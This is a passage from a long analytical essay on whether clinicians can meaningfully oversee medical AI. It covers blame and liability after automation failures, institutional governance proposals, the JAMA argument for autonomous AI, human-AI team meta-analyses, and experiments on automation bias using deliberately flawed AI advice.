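Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not on this aircraft.

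Elish notes that, under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Regulators certify the software, but nobody certifies the combination of software and pilot. Medical AI has a similar gap. The bladder cancer review cites an analysis of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices, only 8% of which had been evaluated with a human in the loop.

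Green's example from Detroit is closer to modern AI. Police there arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, and the police chief told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" but the investigation. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers. But the case gives defenders of human review some support, since a careful officer could have prevented the arrest if the match was clearly wrong.

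Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The technicians' screens showed that no dose had been delivered when it had. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that crumple zones are likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident, when the operator visibly did something and the facts are still unclear. She credits automation with making flying much safer and is not arguing against it.

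Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues apply a similar idea to doctors' legal position in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*. For medicine, much of this is still a prediction. The thyroid patient is hypothetical, and Elish's two main accidents involved a reactor and an aircraft. These examples show how the nearest person can be blamed, but not how often this happens to doctors who use AI.

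### What the critics would do instead

If a professional cannot make a system safe by checking its outputs, someone has to make it safe before the outputs reach her. Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which a government agency must justify an algorithm before adopting it for important decisions. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. For the others, the agency would have to consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

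Green would let software make most or all decisions that follow clear rules if tests have shown the algorithm to be reliable. He warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, he thinks people should decide without it. In cases between these two, he thinks people should use the algorithm only if studies show that it improves their decisions.

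An agency that wants its staff to oversee an algorithm would have to test them too. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who will use the system. Once the system is in use, the agency should record overrides and check them for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the system is used. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

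This proposal would require officials to assume that human oversight does not work until someone shows that it does. It would be fair to ask Green for the same evidence about his own scheme, which he supports with analogies to existing procedures. A committee or council can approve things as carelessly as a tired doctor. But a committee can also review results from thousands of cases and refuse to buy the system.

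Price divides the governance of medical AI into three levels. National bodies such as the FDA test products, hospitals check that a product works with their own patients and equipment, and clinicians check individual outputs. He thinks the first two levels leave too much to the third. Under FDA guidance, for example, software should give clinicians enough information to review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Local testing would have caught the pneumonia algorithm's dependence on one hospital, but many small hospitals lack the staff for such testing and rely on their clinicians instead. Price therefore wants policymakers, non-governmental organisations and academic medical centres to develop standards that these hospitals can use.

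As long as clinicians remain in the loop, he wants hospitals to decide whether clinicians are there to verify results, explain them kindly to patients, or both. Hospitals should also monitor how well the clinician and the software perform together. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) similarly recommend asking how a team of humans and AI can make decisions safely, rather than how to put a human in the loop so that AI decisions are safe.

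In the longer term, Price would have developers test their products with minimal oversight by clinicians, to find out whether the products are safe where expertise is scarce. Experts would then audit random samples of cases. His position is close to that of people who would remove the professional altogether, and he accepts that sometimes there will be no human in the loop. But he would ask developers to show first that a product works in those conditions.

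Abulibdeh and colleagues want to shift power to communities, which would govern these systems and have the authority to suspend harmful ones. They would also make the organisations that design and deploy AI liable for more of the harm, and treat its output as only one input to a clinical discussion. The Duke and Erasmus MC authors concentrate on the hospital, which they say should build the conditions for good judgment into every stage of a system's life, from buying it to retiring it.

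These proposals have a practical advantage over asking doctors to be more careful, because a vendor can fix a faulty threshold once for every hospital, while staff must heed a warning on every shift.

### What institutions learn from frontline staff

Defenders of the professional's role can reply that institutions depend on what the professional observes. In the Therac-25 accidents, the technicians' only sign that something was wrong was patients' reports of pain. An auditor reading only the machine's records would have missed those reports. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps child welfare workers in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate, and Green himself acknowledges an evaluation which found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

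Spot-checks also often miss rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one patient in 1,000 and a hospital audits 200 cases at random. The chance that the sample includes an affected patient is about 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, the hospital would have to audit about 3,000 cases, and the auditors would still have to recognise the fault.

The critics can accept all of this, because noticing a recurring fault is much easier than catching every instance of it. Suppose each doctor has a 10% chance of noticing a certain error. She is a poor safeguard for individual patients, since she misses nine out of ten such errors. But if the error occurs 50 times across a hospital, and the doctors notice it independently of one another, there is over a 99% chance that at least one of them will notice it. One report could then be enough to get the tool fixed. The doctors' chances are not really independent,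 since an error that fools one of them may fool them all, but the two tasks still differ greatly in difficulty.

This only works if someone acts on the report. The managers at Three Mile Island knew about the filters and did nothing. It also requires staff to record why they overrode the tool. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. These steps produce useful information, but the extra work might make the thyroid doctor accept a flag she doesn't believe. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons for a sample of accepted outputs, so that agreeing with the tool isn't always easier.

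An error report comes too late to help the patient whose case prompted it. When an error can do serious harm within minutes, a committee cannot intervene in time, and the professional in the room may be the only person who can. The critics' proposals would reduce how often she has to intervene, but she would still need the authority and the means to stop the system.

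## The case for removing professionals where AI alone does better

Price accepts that some AI will work without a clinician, once its developer has shown that this is safe. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla go further. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, they argue that AI alone is likely to give better care in much of medicine than doctors who use AI, and that doctors who try to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. Medical computing has traditionally assumed instead that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone, which *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls the "fundamental theorem of informatics".

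### The *JAMA* essay

The essay covers the thinking part of medicine, not surgery or childbirth. Its authors claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks:

- getting the relevant information from a patient;
- drawing up a list of possible diagnoses;
- deciding which tests to order;
- prescribing treatment that follows the guidelines;
- managing chronic diseases.

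They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skills. They also say that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than people working with AI. If both claims are true, a hospital that makes doctors review a superior AI is paying for worse care. The authors forecast that such AI will probably be ready for real use in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Emanuel (2026) claimed only "some" in the title of a September article for STAT, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*.

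Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. Even a doctor who caught every mistake such a system made would do net harm if she wrongly changed more than about one in 1,000 of its right answers. This calculation assumes 99.9% accuracy, and medical AI may not be close to that.

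Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, used to reject this view. According to TecnoAndroid, when Vinod Khosla told him at conferences in the 2010s that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, Emanuel replied that the work was too complex. He reconsidered after Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, sent him the manuscript of a book on medical AI. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, a research fellow at Penn, then reviewed the studies published since January 2024 that compared doctors with AI.

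The other two authors have money at stake. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, his son Neal's company. According to Southwick, Neal Khosla has written that Curai's mission was to prove that AI "could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine". Curai still keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing authors with these interests on this subject. The conflict matters most where the essay depends on its authors' judgment, as in the choice of studies and the date of 2030, because other people carried out the cited studies and readers can check them.

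### AI against doctors

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main studies behind the claim about the five tasks. In one, Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text, conducted 159 simulated consultations. Physician evaluators rated its questioning about the patient's complaint favourably 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. In another, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of the same cases. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that, on a set of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did. Its tests cost $2,396 a case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians' tests.

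In two other studies, AI diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors did. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports a test of MIRA, a German system that questions patients, orders tests and prescribes within a simulated hospital record. A second AI played each patient, using the real patient's record. MIRA made the right diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 emergency cases, against 78.1% for four experienced specialists. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model read the first notes on 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. Its diagnosis was right or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors.

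Some of these comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. Those in the Microsoft study had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors would normally consult on a difficult case. But the studies probably understate what AI can do now. Many tested models that newer ones had overtaken by the time the results appeared, and most of the studies in the *JAMA* review predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The physician Vinay Prasad considers it "absolutely possible" that AI will make some medical decisions better than most doctors, and was surprised that anyone would disagree.

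Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge a few recent studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and cases with unusual features. MIRA's error rate of about 12% is also far higher than Emanuel's 0.1%. When an AI is wrong in one case out of eight, a reviewer has many errors to find, and whether she improves on it depends on how well she can tell which cases are wrong.

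### People and AI together

The claim about teams comes largely from a study that predates most of this work. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. At least 20 were in medicine, and others used students or paid online workers. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

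People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks in the pool, which used the same interface and the same kind of participants, illustrate this. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Compared with the AI alone, human involvement added four errors per 100 hotel reviews and removed 17 per 100 bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest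 that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Emanuel and his co-authors offer another explanation, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. They report that about 75% of studies on the subject found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion is almost the reverse of automation bias, which makes review useless but leaves the AI's accuracy unchanged. The objections that review is a rubber stamp and that it degrades AI therefore concern different behaviour, and a hospital would need to know which its own doctors are prone to.

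The 2024 result supports the essay less strongly than it first appears to. Almost 98% of the variation between its effects came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because the better of two measured scores tends to be one that was lucky, although this can't explain a shortfall as large as 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, and their small average gain was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to look for better ways of combining people with AI, and do not conclude that combining them is a bad idea.

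In October 2026, the same team repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. The researchers call this finding exploratory, since the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too. They checked the AI agents' work on 30 papers at each stage.

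Neither analysis is specifically about medicine. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely do better than each alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time. Emanuel and his co-authors cite the conclusion that such teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. If review brings no gain but does no harm, the argument for dropping it is that it takes time and money, and a hospital could still decide that other benefits justify keeping it.

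Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also reported mixed results in January, in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI "did not universally outperform" it, which implies that they sometimes did. The combination did not clearly save time either. Across the three studies that measured time, the average difference was 0.4 minutes, with an interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates stayed at about 26–36%. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. These error rates are a problem for both sides of the argument, because the clinicians did not remove the errors and a model working alone would have nobody to check for them.

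Some studies have found the gain that the old theorem predicts. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* covers work by Lam, Calvo Latorre, Yiu and colleagues (2025), who found that physicians' input improved generative AI's diagnoses of complex cases. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of one clinician and one language model were more accurate than those of either alone. Mixed groups of medical students and models also outperformed groups of clinicians. Pooling answers can help if people and models make different mistakes, and it doesn't require anyone to review another's answers.

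### A change of workflow

Doctors may do badly with AI only because they have poor ways of working with it. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, physicians who could consult a language model did significantly worse than the model alone. Many had little practice with generative AI, and 32% had never used it. Several of the researchers then ran a new trial on the same cases to test whether a better arrangement would help.

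Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently of the doctor, then describe where the two agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. They randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Two physicians who did not know whose answers they were reading marked them on a 19-point scale, which gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

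Doctors with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases scored 75% on average. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. Its lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant.

The order made little difference to the total score. The three-point gap could easily have been due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly.

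The structured comparison may have mattered more. In the earlier trial, access to an ordinary chatbot had not significantly improved doctors' scores. Here they rose by seven to 10 points, although the model alone did about equally well both times. However, the trials took place a year apart with different doctors. In the second, only 8% of the doctors were new to generative AI, and a researcher showed them how to enter a case. Any of these differences could have contributed. The difference between the trials' results suggests that the penalty for adding a doctor depends partly on how she and the AI work together, but it provides no evidence that she improves on the AI. With only 30 AI answers to compare against, the second trial could easily have missed a small loss from adding a doctor.

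Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem with asking AI for a second opinion. When doctors entered their diagnoses first, the AI's list included all of them in 48% of the cases sampled. When the AI went first, this happened in 3%. The model was told to ignore the doctors' views, but it seems to have been influenced by them anyway. If a hospital used such a system to check its doctors, the AI would often repeat their opinions.

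### From written cases to patient care

In a written case, somebody has already decided which symptoms matter, examined the patient and left out most of what was irrelevant. Everett and colleagues point out that this work was already done in their trial, and that the format may favour language models, which learned from texts that include similar cases. Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it starts from a "curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in its way, but he has doubts about what happens before the facts are curated.

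He relies on an Oxford study, Bean (2026), in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when members of the public described a case to it than when it received a full clinical description. In a reply that Wachter published in September, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing someone else's illness. One of them turned "the worst headache of their life" into a bad headache, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that a real patient would have told the AI how bad it was. This is a reasonable criticism, but real patients also forget or play down symptoms. AMIE, which they present as better than doctors at taking a history, was also interviewing actors rather than real patients.

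Their better evidence comes from 461 real visits to a virtual clinic at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made her own. Experienced physicians judged the AI's recommendation optimal in 77.1% of cases and the treating physician's in 67.1%. So, at least in this setting, AI can outperform physicians even when it gathers the facts itself.

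Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* explains that the setting was narrow. The patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. The judges were not blinded, so their opinions of AI could have affected their verdicts. Doctors with access to the AI's recommendations may not have read them, and any who didn't were not reviewing its advice. An AI that withholds recommendations in the cases it should leave alone also allows a clinic to divide the work, with the AI handling the rest by itself and doctors starting afresh on the cases it declines.

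Even a better recommendation may not leave the patient better off. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji bases this objection on the quality improvement movement, which has spent decades trying to improve hospitals by measuring them. The movement distinguishes structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what staff do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals often improved on a process measure without improving care, because some popular measures had little to do with outcomes and others missed things like trust and unintended harm. Most of the studies in the essay measured processes, such as taking a history, choosing a test or following a guideline.

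Ranji's example is a randomised trial of AI advice in Kenyan primary care clinics. The AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans, but did not affect how often treatment failed. Emanuel could fairly object that the clinicians used the AI as an assistant, so the trial did not test AI alone. He can also point to a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care. This is much closer to something a patient would notice, but finding an insulin dose is one of the more mechanical tasks in medicine, with a numerical target and frequent feedback.

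Averages can also hide rare, severe errors. Suppose that among 10,000 patients an AI makes 500 mistakes, 20 of them life-threatening, while doctors make 1,000 mistakes, 10 of them life-threatening. The AI is wrong half as often but endangers twice as many patients. A test on 300 of these patients would probably include none of the life-threatening mistakes, whether by the AI or by the doctors, so the AI would look better. If 300 cases pass without a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. For the 56 cases in the Microsoft study, the figure would be about 5%. In the MIRA study, specialists found no dangerous drug interactions or wrong doses for patients with kidney disease. That is reassuring, but a national service would have thousands of times as many patients.

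*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025, yet describes the evidence base as opaque. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, said that the case made in the essay by Emanuel and his co-authors "remains unproven" because the studies were not based on real-world medicine. Emanuel and his co-authors largely concede this. They say that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that language models can behave unpredictably when researchers try to cause errors.

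None of these gaps shows that doctors do better. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite estimates that US doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older people living at home are prescribed drugs listed in guidelines as unsuitable for them. Rare, severe errors by doctors are just as hard to count in a small study. As Emanuel told Southwick, nobody knows exactly how often doctors get a diagnosis wrong, so there is no firm figure to compare with AI's error rate.

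### Wachter's doorman

Wachter's book describes a future in which the best care comes from doctors using AI, and care by AI alone is medicine's "economy class". If Emanuel is right, patients who paid extra for a doctor would get more attention but a less accurate diagnosis.

Wachter still expects people to want the doctor, and he explains why with what he calls the doorman fallacy. Expensive buildings with automatic doors still employ doormen because doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Likewise, doctors break bad news and help patients work out which option is best for them, and a study of diagnostic accuracy would measure neither.

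Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen does not kill anyone. They compare a doctor in the loop to a driver in a car with automatic safety features, and cite an estimate that such cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless ones would. The comparison assumes that AI alone is safer than a doctor working with AI, which is what they need to prove. Researchers can count crashes by driverless cars on public roads, but nobody has yet counted deaths among patients treated by AI alone.

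The two sides agree more than the analogies suggest. Emanuel and Baker-Butler sensibly ask whether a doctor's other contributions would outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping her involved. She can break bad news without having any say in the diagnosis, but the roles are harder to separate when she helps a patient choose between a risky operation and a quieter final year, because what the patient tells her should change the treatment. An AI might manage that conversation too, but a score for following guidelines would not show whether it had.

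### Licensing autonomous AI

Wachter and Emanuel have also proposed, with Bergman, licensing AI to see patients by itself. Hurroz's *Six Reasons We Are Not Ready for Autonomous AI Doctors* opposes the plan but quotes its definition of autonomous clinical AI as AI that makes decisions about care, including diagnosis, treatment and who needs to be seen urgently, "without clinician review of each case". This definition rules out approval of every decision beforehand but would allow doctors to check a sample afterwards, which is also what Price wants in the longer term. Hurroz prefers AI that remains a tool and gives clinicians their work back.

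The proposal addresses a problem that Emanuel raised with Southwick. AI needs testing in real clinics, but the regulatory, liability and payment rules were written for care that a clinician supervises, which discourages testing. The medical reference service epocrates notes that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. A licence could make testing easier by permitting limited use under supervision. But if regulators granted it based on the exam-style results that exist now, it could also let AI into practice before the evidence is good enough.

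A licence for software would have to differ from a doctor's. It should cover a particular version of a model and lapse when the company changes it substantially, because a company can replace a model overnight, while a doctor changes little in the month after her exams. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, but a fault in a widely used model would affect every clinic that uses it at the same time, so regulators would need a way to suspend it everywhere within hours. The company that sells the model or the hospital that uses it would have to answer for any harm, since a model can't be sued or lose its livelihood as a doctor can.

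The licence should also be limited to tasks where AI has outperformed both doctors alone and doctors with AI, in studies of real patients that measure outcomes that matter to them. Utah is already testing AI renewal of stable prescriptions, with physician review reduced in stages, and this task could plausibly meet that standard much sooner than diagnosing chest pain. Hospitals would still have to keep enough doctors in practice to take over during power cuts and cyberattacks, as Emanuel himself accepts.

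## Can professionals tell when the AI is wrong?

To find out how many AI errors professionals catch, researchers have given them advice that was deliberately wrong in some cases.

Telling when an AI is wrong can involve three different abilities:

- judging the case, which means reaching the right answer without help;
- spotting a wrong output, which means recognising that this particular answer is mistaken;
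- noticing a decline, which means realising that the system now makes more errors than it used to.

A doctor can have one of these abilities without the others. She may know enough to diagnose a patient without help, yet accept a wrong suggestion because she read it before she had thought about the case. She may correct five wrong outputs in March without realising that there was only one in February. Most of the experiments record only whether the final answer was right, so their results don't fully separate the ability to judge the case from the ability to spot the AI's error.

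### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases. Doctors in both groups could ignore the recommendations and use conventional resources instead.

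Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

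These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it would have put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed ones. So the trained doctors were probably right more often than not, even when the advice was wrong. The 62% isn't a catch rate, because it would also include doctors who gave the right diagnosis without ever opening the recommendation.

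In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that every participant in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell from the results whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether partly flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each scan came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

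In the table below, a correct rating after a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, and an incorrect rating after a right suggestion counts as a false override. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages using the earlier formula for review.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Error rate after review, if 30% of suggestions are wrong | AI error rate above which review helps |
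|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 35.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.7% | 28% |

By this calculation, only the very experienced radiologists improved on the suggestions, and only slightly. The others would have made fewer errors by copying every suggestion without looking at the scan. This scoring is harsh because it counts even small departures from the correct category as errors. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez notes, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

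The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. A hospital with a good AI system would therefore learn little about who catches its errors from each radiologist's overall accuracy. It would have to look at the cases where the AI was wrong.

Another experiment in Sánchez's review shows more clearly that people can miss an error in a case they are able to judge. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. The readers made errors of omission, as Skitka's students did when they missed events that their automated aid had not flagged. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but unlike Qazi's trial, it also measured how people performed without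 AI.

Similar results come from other kinds of diagnosis. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it did not. They felt slightly more confident with the tool on, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy. The problem predates current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites 2004 research on mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

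The catch rates in these experiments vary too much to give a hospital a usable figure. They may also be higher than in ordinary practice, because the advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and half of Qazi's flawed set, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. But a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or repeat an examination, which she can't do with a written case.

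Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain why AI helps with some tasks more than others. A radiologist can look at a suspicious spot that software has boxed and decide, but checking a diagnosis that a language model gives in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making it from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It also wouldn't apply to cancers that the software fails to mark, because the reader has no box to check and has to search the whole image.

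### Wrong information or a bias towards machines

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that results like Qazi's show the effect of wrong information, not a special bias towards machines. Doctors reason from the information they have, so their accuracy would also fall if a laboratory mixed up two blood samples or a colleague's referral letter named the wrong disease, which nobody would call automation bias.

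An experiment could separate these explanations by giving doctors identical wrong advice but telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Both groups should do equally badly if only the information matters, but those who think the advice came from AI should do worse if doctors are biased towards machines. The experiment would also need a group that gets no advice, to measure how much harm the wrong advice does.

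In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate, and asked them to rate the advice and make a diagnosis. According to Sánchez, the same wrong advice reduced the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, an article about the research, concludes that the physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. Asking for both a rating and a diagnosis lets researchers see whether a doctor with the right answer had recognised that the advice was wrong.

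This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for advice that a doctor reads and then follows. It does not settle whether people check less carefully when they can rely on a machine, which is what automation bias originally meant. The breast-screening software left some cancers unmarked, and readers found fewer of those cancers even though they had received no false statement about them. To test whether people trust the absence of a mark more when a machine did the marking than when a colleague did, researchers could show all readers the same marks, tell half the readers that another radiologist had made the marks, and record how thoroughly each group searched the rest of the scan.

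A hospital's response should depend on why doctors accept wrong answers from an AI. If doctors trust machines too much, showing them examples of the machine failing might help. If wrong information misleads them whatever its source, they need independent information, such as another test or the opinion of a colleague who has not seen the AI's answer.

### Explanations and warning lights

One popular remedy is to have the AI explain its output so that a doctor can see when its reasoning is bad. A study covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* tested this with predictions that the researchers had made systematically biased. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time when they saw the biased predictions alone and 63.9% of the time when they also saw explanations, an improvement that was not statistically significant.

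One technical reason why explanations may disappoint is that many are approximations that software calculates after the prediction. They do not reproduce how the model reached it. Sánchez warns that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones.

A more promising remedy is to tell the doctor which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, tested this on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of them saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues:

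- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations;
- a numerical accuracy rating for the recommendation in front of them, with a coloured traffic light.

The ratings were averages of scores from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is worthwhile, although the interval includes effects too small to matter much. Because the physicians saw both cues together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The general statement about accuracy may have done little, since students followed Skitka's aid even though she had warned them it could fail.

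The trial shows that doctors can use a warning, but not that they can notice errors by themselves, because the traffic light helped them do it. If three other models can identify a bad recommendation, a hospital could also use them to block it before a doctor sees it, or to send doctors only the doubtful cases.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to find, because the researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations instead of using mistakes a language model had made by itself. Models that learn from similar texts may share some misconceptions and so miss each other's mistakes. If all three agreed with such a mistake, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and might check it less carefully than without the light. A better test would use errors ChatGPT had made itself and report how doctors did when the light was wrong.

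### Noticing that a system has got worse

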